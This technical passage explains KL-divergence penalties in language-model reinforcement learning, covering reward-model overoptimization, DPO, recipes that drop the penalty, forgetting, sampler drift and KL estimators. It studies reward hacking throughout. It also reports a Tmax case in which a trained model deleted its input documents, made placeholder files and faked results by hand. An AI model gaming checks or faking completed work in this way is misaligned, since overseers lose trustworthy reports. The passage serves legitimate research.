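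Bai and colleagues looked for this bend without a gold model. As Lambert describes in *Lecture 9*, they split their preference data in half and trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half. They then trained the policy against only one model and scored it with both. If the second model's score falls behind the first's as √KL grows, the policy is probably exploiting quirks of the first. This test can't detect errors that both models learned from the same annotators, so the KL at which the scores separate is more likely to be too high a budget than too low. The synthetic setup of Gao and colleagues similarly can't show where the labels themselves differ from what people want.

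### When a KL penalty acts like early stopping

To test the effect of the KL penalty, Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment with several penalty sizes, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL, the penalized runs had a higher proxy reward than the unpenalized run, as the theory predicts, but the same gold reward, regardless of penalty size.

A larger penalty only made the run level off at a smaller KL. If a penalized run settles at 20 nats, this result implies that an unpenalized run stopped there would have about the same gold reward and a lower proxy reward. Gao and colleagues left the penalty out of all their other reinforcement learning experiments because it widened the gap between proxy and gold reward.

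If the equivalence holds, a developer can find a KL budget in one run by training with a weak penalty, saving checkpoints, having people or a stronger judge score them, and noting the KL at which quality peaks. Setting β is then one of several ways to stop near that KL.

Gao and colleagues trusted this finding less than their others. They warned that it "could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters", and they had mostly used PPO's default settings. PPO limits the size of each update, which slows the drift from the initial policy even when β is zero. They didn't know why this indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

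Later results don't settle the question. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares PPO with another algorithm across values of β on one summarization and one dialogue dataset. The two algorithms reached very similar rewards at each KL. That fits a reward-KL frontier that depends little on how the policy is trained, but the reward was the reward model's score, so the comparison can't show what happened to gold reward.

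Stopping a run when it reaches a target KL can end it too early. In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), the KL of the ordinary RLHF run overshot and then came back down as training converged, tracing a hook in the plot of reward against KL. Such a run passes through the same KL twice, and a target-KL rule would stop it the first time, when the reward is lower. The paper's method, ABC, spreads the reward over the tokens of a response instead of giving it all at the end, and it earned more reward than ordinary RLHF at almost every KL.

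*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives more direct evidence against a fixed gold frontier. Its experiments periodically replace the reference policy with a recent copy of the trained policy. For a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on summarization for 1,500 steps, longer intervals between these resets gave more gold reward at the same KL. This doesn't refute Gao and colleagues' result, because resetting the reference is a bigger intervention than changing a constant β, but it does show that the reward model alone doesn't determine how much gold reward a policy can reach at a given KL.

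*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) also plots gold reward against KL for several sizes of policy and reward model. But some of the saved KL values are missing or negative, and the paper explicitly fits no law to them. The early-stopping equivalence is good enough to find a KL budget in a first run, but the evidence for it is too weak to justify ignoring β afterwards.

### How the budget depends on the amount of preference data

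Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on more comparisons tolerate more optimization, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. They didn't find a clean law for this relationship. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that with M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the attainable gain in gold reward grows like √min(log M, K).

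They derive it from a simple selection problem. Every possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. Two limits then apply:

- A policy that moves K nats from the reference can gain at most σ√(2K).
- M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response. The best of N normal draws lies about σ√(2 ln N) above the average, so even a perfect choice among the compared responses gains at most about σ√(2 ln(2pM)).

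Once K passes roughly ln(pM), further divergence can't bring any gain that the data support. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend a budget that grows like ln(pM). With M = 300,000 comparisons, ln(pM) is 12.6 nats if p = 1 and 5.7 nats if p = 0.001. Doubling M adds only 0.7 nats.

These numbers are rough. The probability p stands for how well comparisons on some prompts inform the policy about others, and we can't determine it from a dataset. The rule also leaves out constant factors. Aouad and colleagues prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons can achieve a gain of this order, but their guarantee has ln(p√(2M)) in place of ln(pM), which is 6.7 nats for p = 1. The guarantee doesn't apply for p = 0.001, because it requires p√(2M) to be at least 4 and here it is 0.77.

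Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model for the gold scores and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as proxies. They sampled responses from a fixed 4-billion-parameter model and varied M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt. They optimized against each proxy with best-of-N, which draws N responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. They also did so by reweighting 8,192 reference samples with the exponential formula for the optimal policy. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward on 128 new prompts.

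With noise-free labels, a straight line in √(log M) explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in that peak. For the smallest proxy under best-of-N, it explained 99.2%, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. However, log M explained 99.0%, and a statistical test did not clearly favour either √(log M) or log M. The two curves are nearly the same over the range in this experiment, where the natural logarithm of M runs only from 6.4 to 12.6. For the two larger proxies with clean labels, the tests favoured the square root. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the clean ones, the fits explained about 95–96%, and log M did slightly better for the smallest proxy.

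The experiments support slow growth with data much more firmly than they support the budget rule. The fits describe the height of the peak, not the KL at which it occurs. Best-of-N with N = 8,192 corresponds to only 8.0 nats, and reweighting that many samples can't exceed 9.0 nats, so no test could reach a budget of 12.6 nats.

### Why a best-of-N budget doesn't transfer to reinforcement learning

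Neither optimization method in those experiments trains a policy. Aouad and colleagues leave that for future work, and the difference matters because reinforcement learning spends KL far less efficiently. The usual formula for the KL of best-of-n is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Choosing the best of 1,000 responses gives a KL divergence from the reference of only 5.9 nats. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed much more KL than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold reward, and that overoptimization also began at a much higher KL. Lambert estimates that the KL in their plots is roughly ten times larger for reinforcement learning.

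*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) confirms the inefficiency with newer methods. It estimates the reward–KL frontier from 10,000 base-model samples per prompt. Best-of-N stayed close to the frontier throughout, while PPO and GRPO fell well below it at every KL tested and achieved only a fraction of best-of-N's gain.

Best-of-N only selects among the reference policy's own responses. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, and each step starts from the result of the last one, so the policy can also drift in ways that increase KL without changing the proxy or gold reward. For example, it might start using one harmless opening phrase more often than another. In Gao and colleagues' unpenalized runs, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL, reinforcement learning and best-of-N looked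 much more alike, and they concluded that KL shouldn't be used to compare the amount of optimization across methods.

A PPO run capped at 12.6 nats might therefore stop long before it has gained all it can from the reward model. Multiplying the cap by ten would be a guess, because the ratio depends on the algorithm and its settings. Doubling the dataset probably still justifies a somewhat higher cap for PPO, but not one twice as high.

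Collecting new comparisons from the current policy during the run should help more. Gao and colleagues extended their fitted curve to this case by assuming that a and b stay the same for each new reward model and that the distances d add up. Splitting the same total distance into k rounds would then raise the gold gain by b · d · ln k. In the example above, two rounds would raise the gain at 55 nats from 1.48 to 2.50. They didn't test this prediction, and they expected it to fail when the rounds become too short.

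### When no KL coefficient protects gold reward

A KL budget is useful only if staying close to the reference policy limits the reward model's errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that it may not when those errors are heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed when the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as x grows, so extreme values are rare but still likely enough to matter.

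Suppose the probability that a reference response gets a proxy reward above t is 1/t³. A policy that gives responses with rewards above 10,000 once in a thousand samples, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, adds at least 10 to the average reward with a KL of only 0.02 nats. If the probability were e^(−t), the same change would require a KL of about 10 nats. In the heavy-tailed case, the KL can be even smaller when the high-reward responses are rarer and more extreme. A policy that gives rewards above a million once in 100,000 samples also adds at least 10, with a KL of about 0.0003 nats.

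When the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while its KL divergence from the reference approaches zero, so no positive β prevents this. The formula for the optimal policy also does not apply, because its normalizing constant Z(x), the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy, is infinite.

If gold reward has light tails, a policy with almost no KL has almost the same gold reward as the reference policy. The proxy reward can then grow without limit while real quality doesn't improve. Kwa and colleagues' condition for this outcome is that errors make the proxy heavy-tailed while gold reward is light-tailed, but the errors and gold reward need not be independent. Raising β doesn't prevent it, because exploiting a rarer error always takes less KL. It can't happen when the reward has a fixed maximum, so the result doesn't apply to pass/fail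 scores from a program.

The theorem shows only that such policies exist, and training may not find them. In the example, the reference policy would produce a reward above 10,000 once in a trillion samples, too rarely to come up in any training run. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL would both grow during training.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 responses sampled from Llama 2 7B-chat, the larger model's rewards looked roughly normally distributed. A search for high-scoring token sequences found only improbable text with modest rewards. Using the best of these sequences 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by about 0.02. The search covered a tiny fraction of all possible text, but it found no evidence that heavy tails are a problem for ordinary reward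 models today.

Light tails don't guarantee safety, though. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the error is light-tailed and independent of gold reward, and gold reward has no upper limit, then gold reward grows without bound as β approaches zero. But Gao and colleagues repeatedly saw gold reward peak and then fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that real errors depend on response quality. For instance, a reward model might score very good and very bad responses accurately but make large random errors on average ones. The highest proxy scores would then come almost entirely from average responses, even if all the tails were light. A moderate β can still help in this case, but a very small one selects mostly for errors.

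### The same hump in direct preference optimization

Overoptimization doesn't need a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. Solving the formula for the optimal policy for the reward gives β · ln(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. DPO puts this expression into the reward model's loss, where the extra term cancels:

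loss = −log σ( β · [ ln(π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) − ln(π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂)) ] )

Here σ is again the logistic function and y₁ the preferred response. β determines how far the policy must move to fit a preference. To give the preferred response a modelled win probability of 73%, the bracket must equal 10 at β = 0.1 and 100 at β = 0.01. A smaller β therefore allows more divergence, as it does in RLHF, but DPO never samples from the policy to measure and penalize its KL.

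Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of summaries. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which replace DPO's logistic loss with a quadratic and a hinge loss, respectively. They tried seven values of β for each method. GPT-4 judged how often the resulting summaries beat those in the dataset.

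As KL increased, win rates generally rose and then fell. The 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL than the larger ones at the same settings, and its win rate fell almost immediately. The decline was milder for the 6.9-billion-parameter model and nearly disappeared when that model was trained with IPO. IPO also reached a lower KL than DPO for the same β, so a β tuned for one loss doesn't suit another. A smaller test with Gemma 2 2B on dialogue data showed similar trends for DPO and SLiC.

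Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in √KL, the form they had used for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. The evaluation used 256 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about three percentage points. The data therefore support a rise and then a fall in win rate as KL grows, but not one particular formula for the curve.

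The cause is probably different from the one in RLHF, because DPO never queries a reward model on new samples. Rafailov and colleagues point out that its loss doesn't constrain the policy enough. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and annotators saw only A and B, preferring A once and B once. The loss is then lowest whenever the policy has raised or lowered the probabilities of A and B by the same factor. A policy that puts nearly all its probability on C can therefore have the same loss as one that splits its probability evenly between A and B.

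Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy on preference pairs was clearly related to win rate, so these statistics were little help in finding the peak. With a small β, the best checkpoint often came a quarter of the way through the first epoch, and win rates then fell as KL kept rising. In DPO, divergence from the reference therefore depends on the number of training steps as well as β, and intermediate checkpoints need their own evaluation.

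## Whether to use a KL penalty at all

Many recent training recipes set the KL coefficient β to zero, so the objective doesn't penalize the policy for diverging from the reference model. Most of these recipes use verifiable rewards, and some of the reasons for dropping the penalty don't apply to a learned reward model.

### The case for β = 0

The usual argument against the penalty is that it slows learning. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a direct test, after which the Skywork team dropped the penalty. The team trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that could already reason at length, with β = 0.001, then continued from that checkpoint twice, once with the same β and once with β = 0. In the run that kept the penalty, the KL from the reference fell rapidly towards zero, so the policy was returning to its behaviour before training. The score on AIME 2024,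 a mathematics competition, also levelled off in that run, according to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate DeepSeek-R1.

Even with a β of 0.001, the KL penalty can be substantial for reasoning models because they write long responses. At an average of 0.02 nats per token, a 10,000-token solution is 200 nats from the reference, so the penalty is 0.2, a fifth of the reward if a correct answer earns 1. For a 200-token answer with the same average, the penalty would be 0.004. Length may also help explain another result in the survey, from the Open-Reasoner-Zero project, where the KL penalty held back the growth of responses during training.

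*Kevin* (2025) reports a similar slowdown in a model that learned to write GPU programs and refine them over several turns. The model had begun to produce nonsensical, repetitive text, so the developers tried a KL penalty with β = 0.001, but the reward then plateaued. They stabilized training by aggressively clipping the gradient norm instead, which limits the size of each update without pulling the policy towards its starting point.

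Leaving out the reference model also saves memory and computation. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 18 GB for a 9-billion-parameter reference and 2 TB for a trillion-parameter one. Using a reference also requires a forward pass through it for every sampled response. Someone who still wants a KL curve can load the reference occasionally and measure the KL between it and saved checkpoints.

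The last argument is that a program checking answers is harder to exploit than a reward model. If a higher score means more correct answers, a large KL isn't a problem in itself. Lambert shows a GRPO run on OLMo-2-7B with a verifiable reward and β = 0, in which the reward climbed over about a million episodes while the KL rose and then fluctuated, a pattern he calls healthy.

### When the reward can be exploited

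The case for setting the KL coefficient to zero is weaker with a learned reward model, because without the penalty nothing in the objective discourages the policy from exploiting the reward model's errors. Gao and colleagues' early-stopping result suggests that an unpenalized run can match a penalized one in gold reward, but only if someone stops it in time. A penalty is therefore most useful when neither people nor an independent model is scoring checkpoints.

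A language model used as a judge should probably count as a learned reward model for this purpose. It can grade a response against written criteria, but its grades still only approximate what people want, and a policy can learn which phrases or formats raise them.

Verifiable rewards can also be exploited. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained models to work in a computer terminal on tasks written by another language model. They later had GPT-5.6 Sol review the 14,601 tasks. It flagged 76% for checks too weak to confirm that the work was complete and another 11% for leaking the answer, and found no fault with only 8%. These are one model's judgements, but the developers repaired most of the tasks in response. In a light check of their trained 9-billion-parameter model on a benchmark, they also found two clear cases of cheating. In one, the model accidentally deleted the documents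 it was meant to process, created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the results by hand. Both attempts scored zero, and the experiments don't show whether the weak training checks had encouraged such behaviour.

A KL penalty can't fix a reward that encourages the wrong behavior. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) describes runs that computed the reward from the model's own token entropy, with no external check on its code. Without a penalty, accuracy peaked at 16.6% and fell to 13.9%, and responses grew towards the maximum length. With a penalty of β = 0.005, accuracy peaked at 16.0% and fell to 12.7%, and responses shrank to about 1,000 tokens. The penalty therefore changed how the training failed but didn't improve final accuracy. A larger β might have slowed the decline, but a better reward would have been the useful fix.

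### When the penalty keeps a run stable

The strongest recent evidence against β = 0 comes from *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes training a trillion-parameter pretrained model to reason using reinforcement learning, without supervised fine-tuning first. When the developers removed the KL penalty, entropy collapsed and the reward eventually crashed. With the penalty, entropy stayed at a healthy level and the reward kept improving.

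This seems to contradict the results from Skywork and Kevin, but the runs differ in model size, starting model and much else. Duration may also matter. One attempt to stabilize Ring-Zero without solving the underlying problem didn't fail until around step 2,700, so a run of a few hundred steps could end before a similar collapse appears. Faster learning with β = 0 in a short comparison is therefore weak evidence that β = 0 will also do better in a long one.

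### What developers do

Training recipes for questions with checkable answers often omit the KL penalty. The objective in *DAPO* (2025), a modified version of GRPO, has no KL term. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* lists Dr. GRPO, SRPO and Xiaomi's MiMo as also omitting it. It lists Light-R1 and Logic-RL as keeping the penalty, with substantial improvements reported for both.

Among developers of tool-using models, the GLM-5 team removed the KL penalty "to accelerate RL improvement", according to Lambert, and Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 use neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. Ai2, which develops the OLMo models, has moved in the same direction. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) gives a β of 0.1 for reinforcement learning on mathematics and on prompts with checkable constraints, while Ivison and colleagues, several of them at Ai2, used zero for terminal tasks in 2026. Ai2's *Olmo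 3* (2025) reports that reward rose steadily and KL grew gradually for its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, but that pattern can occur with or without a small penalty.

A published formula may include a KL term that the run didn't use. *DeepTool* (2026) includes a β-weighted KL penalty in its GRPO objective but lists β = 0.0 among its settings.

DeepSeek-V4 uses a reference distribution as a training target. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes how DeepSeek combined many specialist models into one by on-policy distillation, in which the student model generates responses and learns to match a teacher's next-token probabilities on them. The training objective is to reduce divergence from the teacher, so this stage provides little evidence about whether training on a separate reward needs a KL penalty.

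Some developers still use the penalty. *ReviewGuard* (2026) sets the coefficient to 0.1 when training a model for scientific peer review, "to prevent over-optimization". *RL Starts before RL* (2026) uses 0.01 with a program that checks the final answers of a vision-language model. Its developers also stop a run if the reward drops, the outputs become incoherent or entropy changes sharply within a few steps, so they evidently don't expect the penalty to prevent every instability.

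### Forgetting and RL's Razor

Another reason to keep a policy close to the reference is to prevent it from losing older abilities as it learns a new task. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, measured this loss in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using either GRPO with a success-or-failure reward or supervised fine-tuning. They then tested the trained models on unrelated benchmarks for knowledge, common sense, instruction following and programming. GRPO improved the new skill with almost no loss on these benchmarks, whereas supervised fine-tuning caused much larger losses for the same gain.

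Forgetting correlated with the KL between the original and the trained model, measured on prompts from the new task. The often-quoted R² of 0.96 comes from a small image classifier that learned to tell odd digits from even ones and was tested for forgetting on pictures of clothing. In the language-model experiments, the same kind of curve had an R² of 0.71, which is still useful but leaves a good deal of variation unexplained.

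To find out why reinforcement learning stayed closer to the original model, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the science questions. Two trained on the model's own samples and behaved alike, although only one penalized wrong answers. The other two trained on responses from elsewhere and moved further from the original model for the same accuracy, whether or not they used wrong answers. Training on the model's own samples, rather than penalizing wrong answers, therefore seems to limit the drift. These samples already had a fairly high probability under the model, so each update mostly shifts probability among them.

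Low KL also seems to matter more than reinforcement learning itself. In the digit experiment, the researchers calculated which correct labels required the smallest change to the original classifier. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

They also proved that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training with a pass/fail reward converges to the always-correct policy closest to the starting one. If the starting policy can produce any response, that closest policy is the starting policy conditioned on being correct, which is also the limit of the KL-penalized optimum as β goes to zero. For a prompt that the model initially answers correctly 25% of the time, this policy's KL from the starting policy is −ln 0.25, or 1.4 nats. In this idealized setting, a tiny β and β = 0 lead to essentially the same policy. But the proof assumes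 a convex family of policies, which neural networks don't generally form, and real training can end far from this result. In GX-Chen and colleagues' runs on the 1-or-2 task, most policies stopped producing one of two equally rewarded answers.

The result shows that a modest on-policy run with a pass/fail reward may not need a KL penalty to limit forgetting. None of the reinforcement learning runs had a penalty, so the result doesn't show that one is useless against forgetting. With a learned reward model, there is usually no large set of equally good responses at which training can stop, so the policy can keep moving towards higher scores. Shenfeld and colleagues also didn't test very large models or methods that learn from samples generated by an older version of the policy.

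The direction of the KL is another complication, because the forgetting curve uses forward KL, weighted by the original model's probabilities, while the usual penalty uses reverse KL. In the digit experiment, reverse KL predicted forgetting nearly as well, with an R² of 0.93, but the two KLs can differ a lot when a policy stops producing outputs that the original model often produced.

| Policy's probability of B | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
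|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 1.46 |
| 0.000001 | 0.36 | 3.53 |

Reverse KL hardly changes between the last two rows, so the penalty does little to stop B from vanishing. Anyone worried about forgetting can measure forward KL by sampling responses from the reference once and scoring them under each saved checkpoint. Testing the old abilities directly is better, because no particular KL value marks where they begin to fail.

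### Why tool-using tasks shifted attention to the sampling policy

An agent that uses tools may take dozens of turns to finish a task, and some tasks take much longer than others. Developers often run sampling and training asynchronously so that hardware doesn't sit idle waiting for the slowest task. One set of machines generates responses while another updates the weights, so some responses come from a policy that is several updates old. In the TMax recipe, the sampling policy could be up to four steps behind.

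Small numerical differences between the sampling and training software also matter more over a long trajectory. Suppose their log-probabilities differ by independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 per token. Over 20,000 tokens, the errors add up to a standard deviation of 1.4, so about a third of trajectories would have a total probability off by more than a factor of four. Policy-gradient formulas assume that the samples come from the policy being updated, or that the algorithm corrects for the difference, so large mismatches can push the weights in bad directions.

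A KL penalty towards the reference doesn't measure this mismatch. Suppose the reference and the trained policy both give a token a probability of 0.01, while the sampling policy gave it 0.0025. The log-ratio in the KL penalty is zero for this token, although the trained policy gives it four times the probability that the sampling policy did. Conversely, a policy can be far from the reference and still match its sampling policy exactly.

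Ivison and colleagues encountered these problems when training Qwen 3.5 9B on terminal tasks, where runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. Instability increased once trajectories passed 10 assistant turns and didn't appear in pilot experiments with fewer than 5. Computing the model's output layer at higher numerical precision greatly reduced the largest differences between sampling and training probabilities. But Qwen 3 8B was also unstable, even though it had shown no such large differences in its first 100 steps, so numerical error at the output layer is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

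They also tried a small KL penalty, which made the collapse less severe but gave lower reward overall than training without one. The final recipe uses β = 0. They report only the direction of the two effects, without the coefficient or any scores, so readers can't estimate how much a given β would lower reward. The result does suggest that in this setting the penalty reduces the collapse without fixing its cause. Sampling 32 responses per prompt instead of 8 helped, as did replacing GRPO with Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), which directly limits the distance from the sampling policy.

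DPPO compares the probability that each policy gives to the sampled token and excludes the token from the update when the difference is too large. The TMax threshold is 0.1. PPO looks at the ratio of the two probabilities instead, and the two rules can disagree:

| Sampling probability | Current probability | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.01 | 4.0 | 0.0075 |
| 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.15 |

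With the usual clip range of 0.8 to 1.2, PPO restricts the rare token in the first row, whose probability has barely changed, but not the common token, whose probability has moved by 15 percentage points. DPPO restricts the common token and leaves the rare one alone. According to Lambert, IcePop in GLM-5 and a limit on log-ratios in the Kimi recipes serve the same purpose as DPPO, and they also exclude tokens rather than clip their ratios.

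These methods don't guarantee stability. In *Ring-Zero*, IcePop only delayed the collapse until about step 2,700. The KL penalty in that project also kept the numerical gap under control, so staying near the reference may indirectly reduce sampler drift, perhaps by keeping the policy away from tokens on which the two systems disagree most.

Another option is to penalize divergence from the sampling policy. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) does this in its GRPO baseline for small models trained from scratch. When reward came only at the end of each task and was rarely earned, removing this penalty made the error rise during training. Those experiments had no separate reference model, so the result is not evidence for the usual KL penalty.

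### Choosing by type of reward

Some runs combine several kinds of reward. Olmo 3, for instance, used separate checks for mathematics, code, instruction following and general quality. If one β applies to every prompt, whether to use a penalty should depend on the most exploitable reward.

| Reward or task | Where to start | When to reconsider |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | Small positive β | Zero is reasonable if independent evaluations decide when to stop |
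| Model acting as judge | Small positive β | As for a learned reward model |
| Verifiable reward, single response | β = 0 | Add a small β if the run collapses or the policy exploits a check that can't be repaired |
| Long tool-using task | β = 0, with a limit on drift from the sampling policy | Add a small β if collapse persists, and expect it to cost some reward |
| Any reward, when older abilities must survive | As above, with regular tests of those abilities | Add or raise β if their scores fall |

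## Picking a starting value and comparing published ones

Published KL coefficients mostly lie between 0.001 and 0.1, and part of that hundredfold spread reflects different units. Anyone copying a coefficient from a paper also needs to know the scale of the reward, where the penalty enters the update, and how long the run was.

### Why the same β has different strengths

Since the target policy depends only on r/β, multiplying all rewards by 10 has the same effect as dividing β by 10. Tülu 3, a 2024 training recipe from Ai2, gives 10 points for a correct answer, so its β of 0.05 corresponds to 0.005 in a run that gives 1 point.

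Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 over the reference policy's responses to all prompts. This makes β easier to compare across reward models, but the comparison is still imperfect because the target policy depends only on how rewards differ among responses to the same prompt. If half of the variance comes from differences between prompts, the standard deviation within a prompt is 0.71, not 1.

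GRPO's division by the standard deviation s of the group's rewards rescales the reward r again during training but leaves the KL term in the loss unchanged. The update therefore weighs r/s against β · KL, which is the same as weighing r against β · s · KL. The effective coefficient in reward units is β · s, which varies from prompt to prompt. With a pass/fail reward and success rate p, s is √(p(1 − p)). At β = 0.04, the effective coefficient is 0.02 on a prompt the policy solves half the time and 0.0056 on one it solves 2% of the time. When every response in a group earns the same reward, the advantages are zero and only the KL term is left.

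If the KL penalty is part of the reward, GRPO divides both by the group's standard deviation s, so β keeps its reward units. But the penalty alone can then produce large advantages in groups whose responses all earn the same reward. Suppose four responses are all correct and earn a reward of 1, β is 0.001, and their log-ratios to the reference are 10, 12, 8 and 10 nats. The penalized rewards are 0.990, 0.988, 0.992 and 0.990. After normalization the advantages are 0, −1.41, +1.41 and 0, as large as those for a real difference between right and wrong answers. A β of 0.1 would give the same advantages. It is therefore probably better to drop the division by s when the KL is in the reward.

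Placement also determines whether clipping can remove the KL penalty. A penalty in the reward acts through the advantage, so PPO's clipping can remove it along with the rest of a token's update. GRPO's KL term is outside the clipped part of the loss, so it still applies to those tokens.

Many dashboards show KL per token, which adds another source of confusion. With a β of 0.04, a 500-token response that averages 0.02 nats per token has a penalty of 0.4 if the code sums the KL to 10 nats, but 0.0008 if it multiplies β by the average. GRPO averages both the advantage and KL terms over tokens, so the two divisions by length cancel and β still sets the penalty per nat summed over the whole response. The penalty per nat changes with length only if the code sums one term and averages the other. Loss aggregation can also hide a length bias, which Verma (2026) covers in a chapter of *What Broke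 & Why*, a practitioner's book on training with verifiable rewards.

Some papers define β differently. *RLAIF* (Lee et al., 2023), which replaced human preference labels with a language model's, maximized (1 − β) · r − β · KL. Dividing by 1 − β gives the usual objective with a coefficient of β/(1 − β). A β of 0.05 becomes 0.053, a negligible difference, but 0.5 becomes 1.

A β from Moonshot AI's Kimi K1.5 or K2 isn't comparable at all. Fawkes and Hartford (2026) explain in *f-Trajectory Balance* that the Kimi loss is the squared difference between β · ln(π/π_old) and the reward minus its batch average, leaving out a normalizing constant. π_old is the policy that generated the samples, so β limits the size of an update rather than the distance from a frozen reference.

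Resetting the reference policy also changes the meaning of β. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows that k rounds of training, each using the previous round's optimum as its reference, have the same target policy as one round with β/k. For example, five rounds at β = 0.05 have the same target as one round at 0.01. In the experiments, resets and the lower β gave equivalent proxy reward, but resets gave significantly higher gold reward.

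### Three estimators of the KL

Training code usually estimates the KL with one of three formulas that Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared. For a token sampled from the policy, let ρ = π_ref/π be the ratio of its two probabilities. Then

k1 = −ln ρ

k2 = ½ · (ln ρ)²

k3 = ρ − 1 − ln ρ

k1 is the plain log-ratio, correct on average but noisy, because large positive and negative values mostly cancel. k2 is never negative and is much less noisy, but its average is slightly wrong. k3 adds ρ − 1 to k1. The average of ρ under the policy is 1, so the addition doesn't change the mean, but it offsets much of the noise and makes every value non-negative.

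Schulman measured all three on pairs of normal distributions. The table gives bias and standard deviation as multiples of the true KL.

| Estimator | Bias at KL = 0.005 | Std. dev. at KL = 0.005 | Bias at KL = 0.5 | Std. dev. at KL = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| k2 | 0.002 | 1.42 | 0.25 | 1.73 |
| k3 | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

Schulman concluded that k3 seems strictly better than k2. This is usually good advice for logging KL, but k3 becomes very noisy when the policy has nearly stopped using a token that is still likely under the reference. Suppose the reference gives tokens A and B probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the policy has moved to 0.999 and 0.001. The true KL is 0.35, but when the policy samples B, ρ is 300 and k3 is 293. The standard deviation of k3 is therefore 9.3, compared with 0.19 for k1. Occasional huge spikes in a k3 curve may thus come from a few rare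 tokens rather than a sudden change in the policy.

k3 also needs samples from the right distribution. According to PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, a documentation page, the result is unbiased only on tokens sampled from the policy whose probabilities the code passes in. On stale samples or a fixed dataset, it still gives a non-negative number that looks like a KL but estimates neither direction of it.

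Better KL estimators exist, but they require more computation. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* proposes a Rao–Blackwellized estimator, which reduces sampling noise by computing part of the estimate as an exact average. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) sums the KL exactly over k chosen tokens at each position and uses a sample only for the rest. This gives unbiased estimates of both the KL and its gradient.

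### Why a good estimate can have the wrong gradient

Unbiased gradients are harder to get than unbiased values. When the KL estimate is part of the loss, automatic differentiation treats the sampled tokens as fixed and asks how the estimate would change on those tokens. But a change in the policy also changes how often it samples each token, and the derivative of the estimate leaves this out. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, worked out what remains. The correct gradient is

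∇KL = E[ ln(π/π_ref) · ∇ ln π ]

Differentiating k1 gives ∇ ln π, which averages to zero under the policy, so the penalty adds noise without restraining the policy. Differentiating k2 gives the expression inside the brackets, so its gradient is unbiased even though its value is biased. Differentiating k3 gives (1 − ρ) · ∇ ln π, whose average is the gradient of the forward KL instead of the reverse KL. That average gradient comes entirely from the ρ − 1 term, which was included to reduce noise.

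When the penalty is part of the reward, the code multiplies the KL estimate by ∇ ln π instead of differentiating it. This gives the correct gradient for k1 but not for k3, where the error can reverse the direction of the penalty.

The table shows the average pull towards the reference in the two-token example with β = 1. The pull is the derivative of the penalty with respect to the gap between the two tokens' raw scores. A negative number means the penalty pushes the policy away from the reference.

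| Probability of B, reference → policy | k1 in reward or k2 in loss (correct) | k1 in loss | k3 in loss | k3 in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 → 0.1 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.20 | −0.08 |
| 0.3 → 0.001 | 0.006 | 0 | 0.30 | −0.29 |
| 0.000001 → 0.5 | 3.45 | 0 | 0.50 | 2.95 |

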